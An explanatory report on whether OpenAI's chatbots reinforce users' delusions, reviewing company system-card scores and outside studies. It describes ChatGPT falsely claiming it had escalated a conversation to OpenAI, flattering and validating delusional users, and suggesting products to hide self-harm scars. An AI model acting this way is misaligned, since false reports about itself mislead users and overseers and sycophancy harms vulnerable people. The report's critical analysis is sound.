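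The weekly figure of 0.07 per cent cannot be converted into a yearly one without knowing how long episodes last and how often they return, and OpenAI reported neither. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.07 per cent, if the same people show signs every week, to about 3.6 per cent, if every week brings entirely new people. Platformer cited alongside the figures an estimate that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year. That estimate is useful background, but it covers a different period and a far wider range of conditions.

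### How much did the replies improve?

OpenAI's best-known improvement figure comes from real conversations with users. In challenging conversations about mental health, replies that did not fully comply with the taxonomy were 65 per cent less common than with the GPT-5 of 15 August. This is the most relevant of the company's measures because it concerns the replies users received. But, as with its live sycophancy figures, OpenAI gave only the relative change, not how common these replies had been.

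Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o on challenging mental health conversations. They found 39 per cent fewer undesired replies, in a sample of 677. This comparison matters most for the cases in the press because most of the people involved had used GPT-4o. It is also less favourable to OpenAI, since about three-fifths of the undesired replies remained. Platformer concluded that OpenAI "still has a ways to go".

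The most dramatic figure comes from an offline evaluation of more than 1,000 prepared conversations, in which GPT-5's compliance rose from 27 per cent in August to 92 per cent in October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the scores as 0.273 and 0.926 and says a language model did the grading. The scores measure the share of replies that break no OpenAI policy, and a reply can meet that standard without being good.

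OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, which lowers the old model's score by design. If a teacher gives a student only the exam questions that a classmate of equal ability got wrong, the student will look much better than the classmate. So the 27 per cent does not mean that the August model mishandled nearly three-quarters of crises, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are not typical of real traffic. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole rise, though, because a model that was different but no better would still have failed many of these cases, and the October model failed few.

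The 65 per cent and 39 per cent figures also can't be combined. If they measured the same thing, the August GPT-5 would have given about 1.7 times as many bad replies as GPT-4o, yet OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer in mental health emergencies. The clinicians may have read harder conversations than those in live traffic, or judged them more strictly than OpenAI's software did.

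The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair". Two people answering at random would agree half the time. If the disagreements were random, they would make the difference between the two models look smaller, so the true improvement could be larger than 39 per cent. The disagreements are a bigger problem for the automated test, which applies one written guide to questions on which qualified people differ. As with sycophancy, OpenAI tested the model on behaviour it had trained, so a score of 92 per cent mainly shows that the model had learned OpenAI's rules, and a psychiatrist might still object to some of the replies that passed.

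### Adler's objection

The day after the post, the Times published an essay by Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the Brooks transcript. DT Next's *Moral hazard* reprints it. Adler called releasing the statistics a small step, but objected that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether matters had improved. He thought Altman had provided little evidence for his 14 October claim, and that users deserved more than the company's word. He wanted OpenAI to report regularly on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other kinds of safety data.

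OpenAI did publish comparisons over time, but they all concern the model's replies. It gave only one estimate of the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania, with no earlier figure to compare it to. Adler is right that this leaves Altman's claim half supported, because a chatbot's replies can improve while more people come to it in crisis.

An earlier figure would not have shown for certain whether ChatGPT was feeding fewer delusions, because the share of users in trouble could also fall if vulnerable users left or millions of healthy new users joined. But a sharp rise around the April update would have been hard to attribute to changes in who was using ChatGPT. OpenAI went back and ran its new offline tests on the August model, and it could have tried running its detector on a sample of conversations from the spring, if it still had them.

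*About Chatbot Psychosis*, by the internet ethicist Raicu, quotes an earlier warning from Adler that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good. Regular reports would help because a company that has promised quarterly figures can't easily leave out the bad ones.

### What later system cards report

OpenAI said in October that it would make mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models, and it has largely done so. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), dated 12 November, reports that the more conversational GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on the mental health test than the October model, scoring 0.883 against 0.944. Early measurements with real users suggested a slight improvement instead, but with low statistical confidence, because bad replies in sensitive situations are rare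 and the A/B tests are small.

The same card lists a score of 0.466 for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model that OpenAI had described in September as a safer option for people in acute distress. That was better than the August fast model, as OpenAI had said, but only about half the October fast model's score.

By December the test had become too easy to measure much further progress. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.995 on it in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) replaced it with simulated conversations in which an artificial user tries to draw out bad replies and responds to the model's latest message. These conversations better imitate how Brooks's delusion grew, because the model's replies affect what the user says next.

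OpenAI also changed the scoring. The old test graded only the last reply in a conversation, while the new one grades all of the model's replies and reports the share that break no policy. A model can therefore score highly even if many conversations contain a violation. If each reply had an independent 2 per cent chance of breaking policy, the model would score 0.98, yet about a third of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one violation. Real violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the proportion of conversations with a violation smaller, but OpenAI doesn't publish that figure.

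| Model | Fixed test | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 15 August 2025 | 0.251 | – |
| GPT-5, 3 October 2025 | 0.944 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 0.883 | 0.832 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | – | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | – | 0.999 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | – | 0.981 |

The fixed-test scores for the two versions of GPT-5 are from the November card and differ by about two points from those OpenAI published in October, so small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.985 in March, 1.000 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and 0.984 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that ChatGPT adopted in August 2026. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI cautions against comparing scores from different cards. The rise after GPT-5.1 is too large to dismiss for that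 reason, but the later models all score close to the maximum. The AI blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in that model's mental health measures and noted that they test only for policy violations.

Results from simulated and real conversations don't always match either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm in simulated conversations, significantly below its predecessor's 0.967, yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried Sol on real users. The company kept the simulated test for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra improved on Sol in mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

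All of these scores measure ChatGPT's replies. In October 2025, Platformer hoped that new data within six months or a year would show whether the harms themselves had become less common. More than a year later, OpenAI does not seem to have published a second estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania.

The closest figure is a forecast in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the results. It predicted that replies breaking its mental health policy would fall from 0.03 per cent of conversation turns to 0.02 per cent, or about one in 5,000. OpenAI tested several kinds of violation without correcting for the number of comparisons, so chance could account for some of the change.

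That forecast is useful because it estimates how often bad replies occur in ordinary use, which the October post did not. But it can't replace a count of users. Even the lower rate is twice the share of messages that showed signs of psychosis or mania in October 2025 (0.01 per cent), and there can hardly be more bad replies to such messages than messages. So either the 2026 category covers much more than psychosis and mania, many of the labels are wrong, or such messages have become more common.

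## What have people outside OpenAI found?

Most outside tests that compared the models found that GPT-5 and its successors feed delusions less than GPT-4o did. They also found that the newer models still miss delusions that build up gradually, and that a long conversation can make their replies worse.

### The two tests in the Times

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries cited two tests as evidence that GPT-5 was safer. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, ran one of them with psychiatrists at a Stanford lab directed by Vasan, who had earlier read the Brooks transcript. Vasan told the Times that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the user's symptoms. But it could not pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges.

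Common Sense Media's published assessment, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), is harsher, rating chatbots an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers seeking mental health support. Testers used ChatGPT through teen accounts after OpenAI's October update. They tested 13 conditions, including mania and psychosis, in both single messages and long conversations. They compared ChatGPT with Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, but not with GPT-4o, so the comparison with the older model comes from what Vasan told the Times.

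ChatGPT responded well to single, explicit statements about self-harm but did much worse when signs of psychosis emerged over several messages. One tester, posing as a girl called Lakeesha, wrote that a being named Sphinx talked to her and that God had chosen her. ChatGPT called this "a really powerful thing to feel", suggested talking to a trusted adult, and then asked what mission she had been chosen for. It never raised the possibility of psychosis or told her to get help quickly.

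Common Sense Media concluded that after the October update ChatGPT referred users to trusted adults more often but otherwise behaved much the same in realistic conversations. This could still be consistent with OpenAI's claim of 65 per cent fewer poor replies, because the assessment gives no scores and testers who look for failures will still find some after a reduction of that size. Some of the criticism is also strict. Common Sense Media faulted ChatGPT for engaging with a tester's idea about implants that extract brain waves, even though it had explained that no technology can read thoughts from a distance and advised her to see a trusted adult if she feared it was happening to her.

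The other test, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), came from the MIT Media Lab. The researchers used GPT-5 to write 2,160 variations on 18 reported cases, including Taylor's. In each variation, a scripted user gets steadily worse over about 19 messages. The researchers sent these messages to four models without a system prompt, so they did not test ChatGPT as users see it. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then judged whether each reply made the situation better, worse or neither.

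GPT-5's replies improved the situation 86.7 per cent of the time on average. The rate was lowest for addiction, at 71.6 per cent, a category that included users who could not stop talking to a chatbot. In the hardest group of psychosis scenarios, 19 per cent of its replies made things worse. GPT-5 did worst at the earliest stage of a crisis, when 21 per cent of its replies were harmful, compared with 7 per cent at the fourth stage. Early signs are less obvious, but the earliest stage is also when a chatbot has the best chance of not causing the crisis to escalate.

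In the MIT paper, GPT-5 easily outperformed three openly available models, one of them a community version popular for role play. The paper did not test GPT-4o, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 was "significantly improved", as the Times reported MIT had found. OpenAI's models also wrote the users' messages and graded the replies, which may have favoured GPT-5.

### GPT-4o against its successors

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) at Princeton compared the two models directly in the ChatGPT app in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They used Kimi K2, a Chinese model, to play a user drawn to conspiracies, grand discoveries or manic ideas. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT, copied the answers back and graded them, for 20 turns per conversation. The team ran 14 scenarios on each model, both in the app and through the API, the programming interface that developers use to reach a model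 without the app, for a total of 56 conversations.

In the app, GPT-4o produced three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity. The measure covered flattery, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn, and it flattered the user more often than it pushed back. The two models recommended outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is better if the user is getting worse.

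The app and the API gave different results for what OpenAI presents as the same model. GPT-4o was almost twice as harmful through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 was somewhat better through the API. OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations in the app may partly explain why GPT-4o did better there. If so, some of the "GPT-4o" replies in the app came from another model, and the real difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is larger than threefold.

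The Princeton team also found some independent support for OpenAI's claim of progress between August and October. It compared its API results from early October with those of Spiral-Bench, an earlier test that used the same scenarios in August. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, but the ratio had roughly reversed by October, which fits the timing of the 3 October update. The Princeton sample is small, though, and the human graders agreed only moderately.

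All these tests used invented users, but *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Brooks and others helped the researchers find participants, and OpenAI partly funded the work. The team selected 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, that showed behaviours linked to delusions. It then gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 judged whether the reply showed the behaviour being tested.

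| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Romantic or similar attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Helping the user towards harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns. The researchers picked the excerpts because they contained bad replies, so almost any new replies would look better than the originals. Even GPT-4o's new replies did, although it had written most of the originals. Moore and colleagues also suggest that the app's system prompt and memory made the original replies worse, in which case the test understates the danger to real users.

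GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies less than a third as often as GPT-4o. But the rate for GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, was 32.3 per cent, so part of that drop only reversed an increase that came with GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 was about as sycophantic as GPT-4 Turbo. High reasoning effort reduced GPT-5.4's delusional replies by just 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. This is weak support for OpenAI's September 2025 plan to send distressed users to reasoning models, although that plan involved earlier models.

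The method can't show whether a newer model would have let the conversation get that far, because each reply follows earlier ones written by another model, usually GPT-4o. A model that challenged the user on the first day might never have received the later messages. Yet about 8 per cent of the selected excerpts came from GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, so troubling conversations also occurred with models newer than GPT-4o.

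Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, also found GPT-4o among the riskiest of five models and GPT-5.2 among the safer ones. They wrote a simulated 116-turn conversation with a user called Lee and tested the models after showing them different amounts of it. In an example quoted by 404 Media, Lee believes he lives in a simulation, much as Torres did, and wants to write to his family about it. Gemini warned him that his relatives would think he was having a breakdown and might try to medicate him or lock him up. GPT-5.2 declined to write a letter that presented the simulation as real.

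The most alarming examples from GPT-5 come from clinicians who played patients. King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK tested the free version of ChatGPT with the Guardian, according to Macao News (2025). eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a role-player who claimed to be "the next Einstein" and to have discovered "Digitospirit". ChatGPT went along with the claims and offered to model related cryptocurrency investments. Another role-player said he was "invincible", which is close to an example OpenAI gave in August.

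This test used only a handful of characters and did not compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, so it shows that GPT-5 could fail badly but not how often it did. The OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) includes an assessment that ChatGPT's use had "directly led to harm", but the patients were role-played, so nobody in the test was harmed.

### Recognising a delusion and acting on it

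A chatbot can recognise that a user is unwell and still keep them talking. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models in November and December 2025. The messages come from a stressed, isolated man who sleeps badly, grows suspicious of technology and slides into psychosis, and the chatbot becomes part of his delusion. Four psychology students rated every reply.

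GPT-4o first treated the man's experiences as a possible mental health problem on day 22. The newer models did so earlier, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-5.1 Thinking on day 14, but neither did so consistently until the fourth week or just before it.

But neither version of GPT-5.1 ever advised the man to take a break from the chatbot. GPT-4o did so once, on day 28, and Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models did so on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. GPT-5.1 instead gave him a lot of reassurance. The raters counted phrases such as "I'm here to help you" as emotional support.

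Advice to step away can also come too soon, and Sterna and colleagues criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating the man as ill on day 3. But Claude Opus 4.5 was about as supportive as GPT-5.1 and still advised him on 23 days to step away, so OpenAI need not choose between warmth and such advice. Each model was tested in only one conversation, and the man's messages stayed the same whatever it replied, so small differences between models mean little.

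*Sensing but not alerting*, a small study of simulated conversations about skin complaints, similarly found that ChatGPT often detected signs of a mental health problem but did not consistently recommend mental health care.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that an earlier test, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), found that chatbots reinforced delusions more readily when users only hinted at them. The test used conversations of just 12 turns, and the paper warns that longer, more realistic ones would probably be worse.

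### Do the safeguards hold in long conversations?

OpenAI had acknowledged this weakness on 26 August 2025, when it wrote that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. A model that gives the right answer to a worrying first message might give a dangerous answer to the same message hundreds of turns later.

Such a decline can be quite visible, as it was in the Brooks conversation. Adler ran about 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks through classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had built for their study of emotional use. The classifiers flagged more than 85 per cent of the messages for unwavering agreement and more than 90 per cent for telling Brooks that he was special. Ordinary friendly chats may also trigger them fairly often, so these figures alone don't show that OpenAI could have picked out Brooks among millions of users. But the company already had tools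 that could have pointed reviewers to conversations like his.

Adler also found that ChatGPT had made false claims about its own safeguards. When Brooks asked it to report what had happened, it replied that it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI for review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this. A user who believes the company has been alerted has less reason to contact it himself, though Brooks did contact OpenAI.

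In October, OpenAI announced that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations. That figure comes from a test on suicide and self-harm, so it doesn't measure whether a model keeps challenging a delusion after several hundred messages. Outside testers had doubts even about self-harm. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT offered crisis lines to a tester who said outright that she had been cutting herself. But when a tester mentioned scratching to cope later in a longer conversation, ChatGPT listed products for hiding scars from the swim team. An earlier assessment by Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT's alerts to parents about self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late.

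Moore and colleagues measured the effect of conversation length by adding earlier messages from the same real conversations. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Every 100 extra messages also raised the chatbot's delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often it had already behaved that way, so the decline was not just the chatbot copying its earlier mistakes. Brooks's conversation was far longer than any of these, but nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing at the same rate in conversations that long.

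OpenAI described its main response in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). The company trained its models to connect warning signs spread over a conversation, and introduced "safety summaries" to connect them across conversations. A specially trained model writes these summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT receives them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

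The share of safe replies rose by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent in those about harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, but a share can't exceed 100 per cent, so at most two-thirds of replies about suicide and self-harm had been safe before. OpenAI chose difficult cases for this test, and it may have been harder than the one behind the October figure. Even so, "over 95 per cent" in October clearly did not mean that the company had solved the problem for self-harm.

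The summaries help even less with delusions. OpenAI limited them to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and mentioned biology and cybersecurity as further areas. They might have helped in Taylor's case, but probably not in that of Brooks, who threatened nobody. Delusions often develop over days or weeks, so adding them to the summaries seems an obvious next step, although wrongly labeling unusual beliefs as delusions would also do harm.

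### Patients and plaintiffs

Medical records provide limited evidence of how chatbot use affects patients. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found that AI conversations that worsened psychosis were most common among patients having their first episode. This fits press reports of crises among people with no known history of mental illness, although a first episode can begin before anyone notices it.

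The study recorded a high number of cases after the release of GPT-4o, but its design can't show that GPT-4o caused them. Growing use of chatbots or greater awareness among doctors could also have produced the rise. The study estimated that such cases made up 0.013 per cent of patients with a psychosis diagnosis, which it described as in line with OpenAI's October figures. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the hospital figure counts only diagnosed patients whose records mention harmful AI use, which doctors may rarely ask about.

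Lawsuits may bring out better evidence about individual cases. Media Diversity Institute's *Growing Concerns of Link Between AI and Mental Health* reports that two legal groups filed seven cases against OpenAI in California in November 2025, four for wrongful death and three for people who said they had suffered breakdowns after using ChatGPT. Brooks is one of those three. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking", said it was reviewing the filings, and pointed to its work on training ChatGPT to recognise distress. The plaintiffs have their own chats, but OpenAI holds the records of which model, system prompt and stored memories produced each reply. The courts could order it to hand over those records, along with the A/B test results for HH and the staff messages about sycophancy. The test results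 and messages would help to show how clear the warnings were. If OpenAI settles the cases first, much of this evidence may stay private.
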